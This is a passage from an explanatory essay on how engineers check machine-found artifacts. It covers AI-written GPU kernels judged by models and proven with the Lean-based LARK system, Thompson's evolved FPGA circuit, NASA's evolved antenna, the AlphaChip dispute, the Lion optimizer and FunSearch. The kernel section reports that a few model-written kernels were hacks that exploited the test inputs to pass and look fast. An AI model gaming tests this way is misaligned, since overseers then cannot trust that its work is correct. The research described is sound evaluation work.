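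AI systems may still be able to write fast kernels. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53 per cent of the tasks. Its kernels for chained operations averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed in a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits anyway. The models also had no chance to time their kernels and improve them. Tehrani and colleagues put their fine-tuned model into a full coding agent and report that, by their own checks, it beat PyTorch's compiler on 72.9 per cent of tasks.

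### Two model judges read 453 kernels

After both corrections, 453 kernels still passed every test and ran faster than PyTorch. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, judge each kernel's code.

| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Neither judge flagged it | 405 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Only Claude flagged it | 8 |
| Both flagged it | 6 |

The researchers then reviewed the six kernels that both judges had flagged. They accepted two that were written for one fixed size, as an expert might write them, and called the other four (0.9 per cent of the 453) genuine hacks. When they withheld the test inputs from the prompts for those four tasks, the models wrote new kernels without these faults.

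The true share of faulty kernels is probably higher. According to the paper, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged are incorrect simplifications whose errors stayed within the tolerance. Including them brings the total to 12 kernels, or 2.6 per cent. Most of the 34 that only GPT-5.5 flagged differ from PyTorch in special cases, such as inputs that are not valid numbers, and people could reasonably disagree about those. The researchers report no human check of the 405 that neither judge flagged, so we don't know how many faults both judges missed.

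One of the four hacks paired each row of data with the wrong label. This barely changed the final answer, because that answer was an average over a billion random values. The error could easily have been an ordinary mistake, and a test in which the labels affected the answer would have caught it.

Another of the four may not be wrong. It multiplies the numbers along a row, records the running product and stops once the product is exactly zero, having already filled the rest of the row with zeros. The loop is only a few lines long, but its readers disagreed about what it does. Claude's verdict was that it fails for numbers of 1 or more, and the researchers made a similar claim. But the code they print stops only at zero, and zero times any finite number is zero. The answers are therefore right unless a later entry is infinite or not a valid number, which is the exception given in GPT-5.5's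 verdict. The kernel's speed is misleading, though, because the test numbers are below 1. The product shrinks to zero within about 150 of the 32,768 steps, so the kernel skips nearly all the work.

### Proving a kernel correct

A formal proof can cover every input of a stated kind, including those nobody thought to test. Zhang, Nie and colleagues built LARK, a system in which AI agents write such proofs for kernels and the proof assistant Lean checks them.

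Before they have a kernel to check, the researchers define in Lean how a GPU's threads and memory behave and what each instruction does. They compare each instruction's definition with a real GPU on random numbers. This exposed at least one mistake, where they had defined an instruction that computes powers of 2 as computing powers of *e*. They also need a Lean version of the PyTorch reference.

Each kernel then needs three proofs:

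1. There are no data races. Between one waiting point and the next, no thread may write to a location that another thread reads or writes. The rest of the argument can then treat the threads as if they ran one after another.
2. A reorganised version of the kernel behaves exactly like the original. An agent groups the instructions into loops and blocks, because a proof that follows hundreds of separate instructions soon becomes unmanageable.
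3. The reorganised version computes the same thing as the PyTorch reference.

If an agent makes a mistake, Lean rejects the proof. Together, the three proofs show that, for every input of the stated size, the kernel finishes without a fault and leaves the reference's answer in the output memory.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, with unlimited digits, so it does not cover rounding or overflow. The variance formula that failed the hidden tests equals the standard one in exact arithmetic, so LARK could not reject a kernel for using it. Tests may never reveal a missing wait instruction, but it makes the race proof fail at once. An engineer therefore needs both kinds of check, and LARK's reports include a numerical test result alongside the theorem.

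Zhang, Nie and colleagues tried LARK on 12 single operations in three GPU languages. The best of four smaller models, GLM 5.3, proved 10 of them in two of the languages and 9 in the third, while the two weakest proved only the three simplest. A larger model, Opus 5.5, proved all five of the harder kernels, which combine operations. The failures came from proofs that the models couldn't finish, so a rejected kernel may well be correct. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels to which the researchers had deliberately added a fault, although a system that rejected everything would have done that too. LARK's analysis identified a race or a wrong calculation in 28 of them, which is better evidence.

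A proven kernel can also be fast. In the lowest-level language, all 17 test kernels were faster than ordinary PyTorch, by a factor of 5.5 on average, though the problems were small and took only a few microseconds. But the proofs are expensive. GLM 5.3 cost about $73 for each kernel it proved, while Lange and colleagues spent $5 to find one. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ.

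The researchers also took ten kernels from open-source software for running and training language models. LARK proved nine and rejected the tenth, from a project called llm.c, because of a data race. One thread reads a cell that another may be writing but then discards the value, so the output is correct and testing it would not reveal the race. A one-line change removes the race. The researchers had rewritten all ten kernels to fit LARK, so the theorems apply only to the rewritten versions, not to the code the libraries ship. In nine cases the rewriting changed what the kernel does. In one of these, they removed the step that unpacks compressed weights.

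### What a proof takes on trust

A LARK proof depends on assumptions that Lean cannot check. People have to trust that the definitions match the hardware and that the software launches the kernel as the theorem assumes. They also have to trust the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, which agents help write. Zhang, Nie and colleagues test it on random inputs, but no proof covers it. If it describes the wrong operation, Lean will certify kernels that compute that operation. Someone who lets a model draft an evaluator runs the same risk.

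These assumptions don't depend on the particular kernel, so people can review them once for each language or operation and then accept any number of proven kernels without reading them. If people lose track because there are too many artifacts to read, this is a remedy, at least for knowing what each one does.

ProofWright (Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) requires more human work on each kernel, according to Zhang, Nie and colleagues, who are its competitors. AI agents add notes to a kernel about what should hold at each point, and an existing verifier uses them to prove that the kernel's threads and memory accesses are safe. People have to prepare each kernel and check the notes by hand. ProofWright can prove that a kernel matches its specification only for operations that treat each number separately, like ReLU. But safe memory access is worth proving, and LARK does not guarantee that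 a kernel stays within its allocated memory.

### When a kernel can stay unread

A passed test shows that the kernel agrees with the reference, within a tolerance, on inputs like those in the test. This partly answers the first of the four questions, what the artifact does. The test also gives some evidence about where the kernel will fail, but only for conditions that somebody thought to try. A proof answers the first question for every input of the stated size, in exact arithmetic, and rules out whole classes of failure. Neither a test nor a proof explains why the kernel is fast or how to change it.

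Engineers can often do without those two answers. In the study by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, one of GPT-5.5's kernels combined the steps that follow a matrix multiplication. It ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed in 32-bit arithmetic, while the same approach reached 1.70 times in 16-bit. The researchers explain that combining the steps saves memory traffic, which matters more when the multiplication itself is quick. This plausible explanation doesn't fit their own rough timings. In 32-bit, PyTorch took about 0.95 milliseconds, so the kernel took about 4.5 milliseconds, and a saving too small to matter can't make a kernel that slow. In 16-bit, the later steps took 0.15 of PyTorch's 0.55 milliseconds, so eliminating them entirely would give a speed-up of 1.4, not 1.7. An engineer could still time the versions to decide which to run, and if the requirement changed, she could run a new search instead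 of modifying the old kernel.

This works only if she can swap the kernel out safely, which requires knowing its limits. One of the fixed-size kernels that the researchers accepted handles 64 channels of data and ignores any beyond that. If someone later doubles the width of the model, the kernel will silently drop half the data, although it passed every test at the original size. Somebody has to record the limit and add a check that sends other sizes to PyTorch. To do that, they need to know where the kernel will fail, which a specialist can find out here by reading one loop.

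How much checking a kernel needs also depends on whether replacing it would undo the damage. If a kernel gives bad answers in a running service, engineers can go back to the PyTorch version the same day, but if it has been slightly wrong during weeks of training, the errors have already affected the model's weights, and replacing the kernel won't remove them. A kernel used for training therefore deserves a proof, wider numerical tests and probably a human reader.

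These studies don't establish that machine search produces things people can't read, even though kernels look like the best evidence for it. Expert-written kernels are also hard to read, and none of the studies compared how well a specialist with enough time could explain a machine-written kernel and a similar human-written one. The researchers did explain several machine-written kernels, with some mistakes. They gave most of the 453 to model judges, which suggests that reading them all would have taken too long.

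## Accepting a machine-designed circuit, antenna or chip layout

A circuit or antenna produced by a search may behave differently depending on the particular piece of silicon or metal, the temperature and what is nearby, so an engineer has to find out the conditions under which it stops working before she accepts it. This is less of a concern with a GPU kernel, which will usually give the same answers on another GPU of the same model because manufacturers build processors to behave alike.

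### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with thousands of small logic cells that software can set and connect. The chip had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the waves (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*), but he allowed no clock and no outside components. The search could use only 100 cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the slower wave repeats every thousandth of a second.

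Like Hillis, Thompson used simulated evolution. A string of 1,800 bits determined what the chip's cells did and how they were connected. He began with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone and measured the average output voltage. Strings scored higher the more this voltage differed between the two tones. In each generation, the best string survived unchanged, while mixed and mutated copies of the better ones replaced the rest. After about 4,100 generations the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

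In earlier attempts, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those attempts failed, and he stresses that the score must reward very small improvements. He also had to calibrate the score so that circuits that just copied their input to their output earned nothing, because the search otherwise got stuck on them.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. About half had no chain of connections to the output, so he initially set them aside. A program then froze cells at constant values, one after another, and left each one frozen if that did no harm. This left 32 working cells, including some with no connection through which they could affect the output. Freezing one of these unconnected cells still badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply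 or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Other tones | Steady output above 4.5 kHz and below 1.6 kHz, flickering in between |
| Chip within about 5 °C of 31 °C, as during the search | No errors |
| Chip at 43 °C, heated by a 60-watt bulb | Brief errors on the 10 kHz tone |
| Chip at 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening | Brief errors on the 1 kHz tone |
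| Another part of the same chip | Score about 7 per cent lower |
| Another chip of the same model | Worse performance |

In the new part of the chip, another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

Thompson attributed the circuit's strangeness to his search lacking the restrictions that human designers use. Designers split a system into parts they can understand separately, and restrict how the parts affect each other. A clock, for example, gives every cell time to settle before another cell uses its output. Without such restrictions, the search could exploit anything the silicon did. Thompson believed that a human designer would have needed far more silicon, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. The circuit was hard to understand partly because he had decided beforehand not to require a conventional design.

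### What later analysis explained

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later studied the circuit much more closely. They monitored its power consumption, brought internal signals out to measure them, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips and examined its ancestors from the search.

They found that the circuit measures how long the input stays high, which is 500 millionths of a second for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. Every feedback loop settles within 20 billionths of a second of the input going high, and they could detect no activity after that. When the input drops again, the circuit sets the right output within 200 billionths of a second. Something must therefore record how long the input stays high while the circuit appears inactive.

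Thompson and Layzell could explain what happens next. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the length of the pulse, and two other parts turn this into a steady output. The timing of the signals between the parts is critical. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside the paths of these signals, and changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with those cells. But they never identified the memory. They guessed that charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip, but neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit worked.

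They could still judge whether the circuit might suddenly change its behaviour after running normally for a long time, which is one of an engineer's most important questions about failure. Circuits with feedback loops can do this, and a short test would never reveal it. In this circuit, the loops return to the same settled state every time the input goes high, so such a change is very unlikely.

Thompson's circuit supports the first of the three accounts of how people lose understanding, that machine search finds artifacts people cannot interpret. Two specialists with plenty of equipment and only one circuit to study still couldn't explain its central mechanism. But there was no human design of similar size to compare it with, and other searches may not have the same freedom.

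### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) needed antennas for three satellites, each about half a metre across. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved the antennas as sets of instructions for bending wire, such as going forward by a certain length or turning by a certain angle. The search minimized a score that multiplied three numbers, which measured how much of the signal the antenna reflected back, how far its strength fell short in each direction, and in how many directions it missed the minimum. A good value for one could make up for a poor value for another, so a low score did not prove that an antenna met every requirement.

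While the first antenna was undergoing tests for flight, the mission moved to a much lower orbit, and the antenna now also had to work directly overhead. The team couldn't simply change the score and run the search again, because they had restricted the search to antennas with four identical arms, and that symmetry leaves a blind spot overhead however the arms bend. They switched to a single arm and ruled out branches, which had been difficult to make precisely. Because the satellites spin about 40 times a minute, they also began to penalise designs whose signal varied as the antenna turned.

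The new score included a safety margin. Engineers express an antenna's strength in a given direction in decibels, relative to an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. In the most important directions, ST5 required at least 0 decibels, but the search's target was 2. A strength of 1 met the requirement but received 1 penalty point, while a strength of −1 missed it and received 5. The score then weighted these penalties by direction.

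In less than a month, the team changed the software and evolved a new antenna. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes the changes to the search as minimal, but somebody who didn't know about the blind spot could have kept running the old search without success.

Linden and colleagues call the antenna's structure unusual and organic-looking. They do not explain each bend, but they tested the finished antenna in an echo-absorbing chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and it met the requirements. On a model of the spacecraft, two conventional antennas together were 38 per cent efficient, one conventional and one evolved 80 per cent, and two evolved 93 per cent. NASA launched the satellites in March 2006.

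This antenna was much easier to accept than Thompson's circuit. The search used a simulator, so it could exploit only the effects built into it, and testing in the chamber then provided a separate physical check. Thompson scored every candidate on the same physical chip he wanted to use, where the search could exploit effects that nobody had identified.

### Radio chips with random-looking metal

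In 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues published a method in *Nature Communications* for designing the metal structures that carry and combine very high-frequency signals on a chip. Engineers usually choose a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. This method can produce a design of almost any shape in minutes, because a trained neural network predicts the behavior of a proposed metal pattern much faster than a full simulation would.

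Many of the designs look random. Sengupta said in Princeton University's announcement that humans cannot really understand them, although the designs can work better than conventional ones. He also said that people still have to correct some of the tool's mistakes.

Sengupta's remark seems to be about why a shape works. It is easier to establish what the shape does, because a piece of metal has no hidden internal states. An engineer can measure how it passes and reflects signals at each frequency, and apart from stray effects on its neighbours, those measurements fully describe its effect on the rest of the circuit. She can also model the shape in an ordinary simulator, using well-known physics. But she lacks a short explanation that connects the shape's features to its behaviour, and without one she probably can't adapt it by hand. Sengupta was giving a designer's opinion, and only a test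 with specialists would show how much they could work out.

### The quarrel over Google's chip layouts

Before a chip can be manufactured, engineers have to position its large blocks, such as memories, so that software can fit in the small cells and the wiring. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported that a learning system could position the blocks in under six hours, with results at least comparable to those of human engineers, who need months. Google later named the system AlphaChip.

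AlphaChip places one block at a time on a grid. After placing them all, it receives a score that combines estimates of wire length, wire crowding and cell density. Engineers want a fast, small chip that uses little power, and the score is a substitute for that goal. They learn more about how well a layout meets the goal after software has routed every wire, and they learn the rest from the manufactured chip.

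Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, set out to check the claim. They compared AlphaChip with human layouts and with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually becomes less willing to accept bad ones. Both did better than AlphaChip. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the first version of the study had not run their method properly. Cheng and colleagues have since repeated it with these changes:

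| Google's objection | Change in the later study |
|---|---|
| The system had no training on other chips | They started from a trained model that Google had released, and also tried training their own |
| 26 programs gathered experience, instead of 512 | They used 256 |
| It used 8 GPUs instead of 16 | They kept 8, but matched the amount of data in each training step |
| Training stopped too early | They doubled its length and repeated runs on the larger designs that did not converge |
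| The test chips used old technology | They added designs for modern 7-nanometre processes |

They report that human layouts and annealing still beat AlphaChip, with far less computing. They also improved their annealing program, which now scores up to 26 per cent better than the previous version in the same time and with a quarter of the resources. How good a new method looks depends on how much effort went into the alternative, as with the kernels compared against a slow PyTorch setting.

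The two sides also disagree about what Google has disclosed. Goldie and colleagues call AlphaChip fully open-source, and the code for the learning system is public. But Google released two other parts, including the one that calculates the score, only as executable programs, without source code, so Cheng and colleagues had to reconstruct them. They also found that the public code differs from the 2021 paper. The paper describes linking components according to how many storage elements lie between them, which affects timing, while the code uses only direct connections. Cheng and colleagues say that neither the code nor the data was fully available as of November 2025. Goldie and colleagues say in turn that they did not receive the detailed circuit descriptions behind the replication's main results, despite more than ten requests.

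Researchers also argued over a hidden input, a rough layout from an earlier design step that Google's software used to group the small cells before AlphaChip started. Cheng and colleagues found that results got worse when they replaced this layout with one that piled everything into a corner. Goldie and colleagues objected that this produced useless groups, and instead tested the software without any rough layout. On the one block they report, the wires became slightly shorter and the total timing shortfall grew by about 5 per cent, which they describe as no degradation.

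For an engineer who has to accept a layout, the most important disagreement is over how well its score predicts the final measurements. Cheng and colleagues tested this on one design. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the score reached 0.26 for wire length, 0.20 for the worst timing error and only 0.05 for power. Goldie and colleagues reply that the correlation is weak but positive, that the design used old technology, and that the study left out layouts with poor scores. Even so, a better score doesn't guarantee a better chip, so the engineer still has to route the wires and measure the result.

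In May 2020, according to Goldie and colleagues, the Google engineer responsible for each of 20 blocks ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. AlphaChip also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Outsiders cannot check these results, partly because licences forbid publishing such comparisons. The team that designs Google's AI processors still took a long time to trust the layouts, but used 10, 15 and then 25 of them in three successive generations. This is good evidence that the layouts were acceptable, but it doesn't show whether annealing would have done as well.

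*Nature* added a warning to the 2021 paper in September 2023 while it investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by Goldie and colleagues, who regard this as vindication. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* then announced the release of the trained model. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that Andrew Kahng had meanwhile retracted his favourable commentary in *Nature*. Igor Markov, a prominent critic, told Communications of the ACM after the addendum that AlphaChip was still slower than annealing and no better. The critics also have a stake in the dispute. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and Kahng helped to write a layout program that the 2021 paper claimed to beat.

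As of 2026, nobody has settled the dispute. *DiversePlace* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes AlphaChip and its early successors as slow and often weak at producing valid layouts or handling large designs. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) says that AlphaChip learns inefficiently, and it trains a system on layouts by human experts instead. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in its latest funding round, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). They say that AlphaChip once surprised engineers by arranging components in a ring, and that this layout turned out to work better.

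A ring-shaped layout is unexpected, but anyone can see where each block is and measure the wires. Critics mainly complained about missing code and data, weak baselines and unequal computing, which people could investigate without explaining the layouts. If people could not judge AlphaChip's results, it was mostly because others had withheld what they needed. Layouts may become harder to follow, though. Engineers normally divide a chip into dozens of parts and optimize each separately, but Ricursive optimizes the whole chip at once, which removes one of the divisions that Thompson thought made design manageable.

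### A rewrite in the chip designers' own language

AlphaEvolve has also changed part of a Google chip. Novikov and colleagues gave it a circuit that helps multiply matrices and asked for a version that took up less space and used less power. The circuit was already highly optimized, but AlphaEvolve found a simple change that removed unnecessary bits. The sum of two 8-bit numbers, for example, never needs more than 9 bits, so a circuit that sets aside 12 wastes 3.

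AlphaEvolve made the change in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use to describe circuits, so Google's chip designers could read the edit and confirm it was correct. The new version also had to pass the usual verification. Novikov and colleagues add that software used later in the design process found the same saving independently. The gain was therefore small, but people could answer all four questions about it. They knew which bits AlphaEvolve had removed and why the circuit didn't need them, and they could restore the bits if a later version had to handle larger numbers.

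### Testing other units and other conditions

An engineer who can't read an artifact in this way has to learn its limits by experiment. Thompson planned to evolve his next circuits on about ten chips from separate batches, each at a different temperature, and with a range of supply voltages. A circuit would score well only if it worked on all the chips. This should produce sturdier circuits, but they would still need a final test on chips the search never used, just as the Borg scheduling rule had to be tested on new workloads.

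Ten working chips are weak evidence that the rest will work, just as a few random inputs are weak evidence that a kernel is correct. Even if 26 per cent of all chips would fail, all ten chips in a random sample would still pass about 5 per cent of the time, and testing hundreds may be too expensive. The engineer can instead choose chips that are likely to differ, from separate batches and suppliers, and test them under the conditions most likely to make them fail, for instance at the highest temperature and lowest voltage expected in use.

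Testing an artifact until it fails also helps. Thompson's circuit worked at every temperature it was exposed to during the search, and only the tests with the light bulb and the open windows showed that its working range extended little further. The engineer can record the range in which an artifact works, which units were tested and in what surroundings. An antenna's record should include the spacecraft model it was mounted on, because nearby structures affect its signal. If the orbit, supplier or casing later changes, the engineer can check the record to see whether the old test still applies.

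The record should also include the metric's limits. Goldie and colleagues say that the weights in AlphaChip's score probably need adjusting for older chip technology, because the wiring becomes crowded in different circumstances. An engineer with only the program and its scores would not know this.

Choosing what to vary takes some understanding of how the artifact might work. Thompson had good reason to test his circuit in heat and cold, because it had no clock and could keep time only through the natural behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

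## Working out why a machine-found result works

An engineer can test an artifact until she knows exactly where it stops working and still not know why it works. People who have explained such a result usually delete whatever has no effect, then switch off the remaining parts to see what each contributes. They look for symmetry, because a symmetric design repeats one idea in several places. They try the artifact at other sizes to see whether the pattern holds beyond the case the machine searched, and if it does, they try to prove it. Finally, they teach the idea to someone else, who has to use it without the machine.

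The procedure can fail. Thompson froze the cells of his circuit one after another but never found its memory. The procedure has worked better on short programs.

### Cutting a training rule down to a few lines

A training rule calculates how to change each of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network does. The rule's main input is the gradient, which measures how the network's error would change if a weight went up slightly. Most developers use a hand-designed rule called AdamW. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes using simulated evolution at Google to look for a better one.

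The researchers wrote AdamW as a short program and filled the starting population with copies of it. Each mutation inserted, deleted or altered one statement. They scored each program by how well it trained a small network, a test that took up to 20 minutes. Each search ran for about three days on 100 chips and produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs.

By the end of a search, about 70 per cent of the statements in these programs had no effect on the output. Software that traces how each output depends on the inputs deleted them automatically, leaving programs about a third as long. The program that the researchers chose still had 12 statements, and they simplified it by hand:

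- One statement calculated a hyperbolic cosine and stored it in a variable that the next training step overwrote without reading. They deleted it, and nothing changed.
- Three statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. For any number except zero that gives 1 or −1, so they replaced all three with the number's sign.
- Two statements limited the size of the gradient and took its arcsine. They deleted these because they saw no loss of quality without them.
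- Two statements mixed the gradient with running averages of earlier gradients. They rewrote these so that the program had to store only one average.

The result is a rule called Lion:

*u* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

*w* ← *w* − *η*(*u* + *λw*)

*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Here *w* is a weight, *g* is its gradient and *m* is the running average. The learning rate *η* sets the step size, and *λ* sets how strongly the rule pulls weights towards zero.

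The last simplification was only approximate. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants in the two averaging statements from 0.899 and 1.109 to 0.9 and 1.1, which changed their product from 0.997 to the 0.99 used in Lion. The influence of old gradients therefore fades about three times as fast in Lion as in the program the search found. This doesn't undermine the paper's results, because Chen and colleagues tested Lion itself. But tidying up an artifact can change it, so the tidied version needs its own test.

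### Switching off one part

Lion uses the gradient twice, multiplying it by 0.1 when it chooses a direction and by 0.01 when it updates the average. Suppose the average *m* is 0.02 and a new gradient of −0.3 arrives. The direction is the sign of 0.018 − 0.03, which is −1, so the weight responds immediately to the new gradient. The average only falls to 0.0168. A simpler rule that updated the average first and then took its sign would get 1 and move the weight the other way.

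Chen and colleagues tested this simpler rule to find out whether Lion needs both proportions. On a small image classifier, Lion reached an accuracy of 79.46 per cent and AdamW 78.89. The simpler rule reached 78.23 with an average that discounts old gradients quickly and 78.19 with one that discounts them slowly. Taking the sign is therefore not enough to beat AdamW on this task. Lion also needs to respond quickly to new gradients while retaining old ones in its average for a long time.

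### Three years of explanations

An experiment like this shows which parts matter but not why they help. Chen and colleagues suggested that taking the sign adds noise, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. In support, they report that one image classifier made more errors on its training data when trained with Lion than with AdamW, but was about 2 percentage points more accurate on new images.

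In 2024, other researchers proved that Lion minimises the network's error under the constraint that every weight stays between −1/*λ* and 1/*λ*, according to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025). The limit comes from the second line of the rule. If a weight is above 1/*λ*, then *λw* is more than 1 and outweighs *u*, which is never below −1, so the weight must shrink. Chen and colleagues set *λ* to 10 for one image classifier and 0.01 for a large language model, which gives limits of 0.1 and 100. Anyone who knows this can predict what a different *λ* will do. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) adapts the method of proof to Muon, a training rule that people designed.

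The constraint does not explain why Lion should beat AdamW. Three years after Lion appeared, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* that a theoretical understanding of this "remains elusive". They suggest that Lion does better because training a network on language commonly produces occasional, extremely large gradients, and a rule that uses only the sign takes a step of the same size however large the gradient is. They prove that Lion still makes progress under such noise, and cite earlier work in which rules related to AdamW can do badly.

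Their explanation fits only some of the evidence. They say that rules like Lion and Muon help most with language models and less with images, where the noise is milder. But in the original tests, Lion clearly beat AdamW on several image classifiers. Language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text no better with Lion than with Adafactor, another standard rule, although Lion did speed up training on two smaller text datasets. Either the large gradients are only part of the reason, or Lion's advantage on images has a different cause.

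People know more about where Lion fails. It moves every weight by a full step, so Chen and colleagues recommended a lower learning rate than for AdamW. *PowerStep* (2026), which proposes a rival rule, reports that Lion came close to AdamW at a lower rate but became unstable at rates where AdamW stayed stable. Specialists can now explain what Lion does, how to adjust it and many of its failures. They can only partly explain why it sometimes beats AdamW, even though the whole rule fits on three lines.

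### A symmetry in an evolved program

In the best case, an explanation leads directly to a better result. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that works much like AlphaEvolve. One of its tasks was to find large *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The points made only of 0s and 1s always form a cap set, which has 2⁸ = 256 points in eight dimensions. FunSearch found an eight-dimensional cap set of 512 points, larger than any found before, though only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

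FunSearch produced this set by evolving a short program that gives each point a priority. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that broke the rule. When the researchers read the evolved program, they noticed that a point's priority depended on whether it had the same value at positions equally far from the start and the end. They used this reflection to write a construction by hand that needs no priorities. It resembles the largest possible cap set in six dimensions, which mathematicians already knew. Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim only "a degree of understanding" of the new set.

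They got more from a related problem, which asks how fast the largest cap set grows with the number of dimensions. A cap set with *c* points in *n* dimensions shows that the growth rate is at least *c*^(1/*n*). The set of 512 points in eight dimensions gives a lower bound of 2.181, less than the previous record of 2.2180, which came from an *admissible set*, a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set with 12 coordinates that raised the record to 2.2184.

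The program behind this recipe treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers suspected a symmetry, and when they checked the recipe, they found that rotating the three values within any group left the set as a whole unchanged. In a set like this, choosing one member determines up to 3⁴ = 81 of them. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry, which made much larger recipes feasible, including one with 237,984 members, and the record rose to 2.2202.

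Reading the program therefore led to 0.0018 of the total improvement of 0.0022, though a longer search without the restriction might have achieved some of that. The growth rate could still be as high as 2.756, the best proven upper limit, so the researchers had not explained how large cap sets can get. But they had found a property that good recipes can have, and it was enough to guide the next search.

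FunSearch's design made its programs easier to read. When programs had the same scores, it was more likely to build on the shorter ones. The language model that wrote the programs had also learned from human code, so its programs tended to resemble what people write. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that traditional simulated evolution of programs lacks this tendency.

### Trying other sizes

FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when each item must be packed as soon as it arrives. A common rule, called best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. The evolved rules do this only if the item would nearly fill that bin, and otherwise usually choose a bin with more space. Suppose no item is smaller than 20, an item of 25 arrives, and two bins have 30 and 60 left. Best fit would put the item in the first bin, leaving a gap of 5 that no item can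 fill. The evolved rules would put it in the second, leaving gaps of 30 and 35 that are both still useful.

This explanation suggests that the rule should do better on longer lists, because more items will arrive to fill the spaces it leaves. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved the rule on lists of one length and then tested it on four sets of problems with increasing numbers of items. They measured how many more bins it used than a theoretical minimum:

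| Test set | Best fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| OR1 (shortest lists) | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 (longest lists) | 4.94% | 2.47% |

Best fit also improves on the longest lists, but the evolved rule's lead over it grows from half a percentage point to about two and a half points. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Changing the item sizes would be a stronger test, because the strategy should lose its advantage if there are enough tiny items to fill every gap.

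Testing a result on tasks of other sizes can also show whether it depends on the conditions of the search. Google wanted a training rule for tasks that could be more than 10,000 times larger than those in the search. In some runs, the search score kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times larger got worse. Chen and colleagues therefore tried promising rules on a task ten times larger. Only the rules that beat the existing one moved on to a task a hundred times larger. These tests had to come before any attempt to explain the winning rule, because there is little point in explaining a rule that works only on small tasks.

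### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 arrangement of smaller matrices, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. In 2025 Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this AlphaEvolve's most striking result. Across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14.

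The claim needs some qualifications. For ordinary numbers, people have been able to do it with 48 multiplications since 1968, using an identity published by Shmuel Winograd:

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so it needs two of these brackets, which makes 32 multiplications for all the entries. The products *a*₁*a*₂ depend only on the row of the first matrix, and the products *b*₁*b*₂ only on the column of the second, so each can be computed once and reused. They add 8 multiplications for each matrix. But the identity assumes that *b*₂*a*₂ equals *a*₂*b*₂, which is true of numbers but not generally of matrices. Strassen's method repeats the same step on smaller blocks, which are themselves matrices, so the identity can't be used that way. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't make this assumption.

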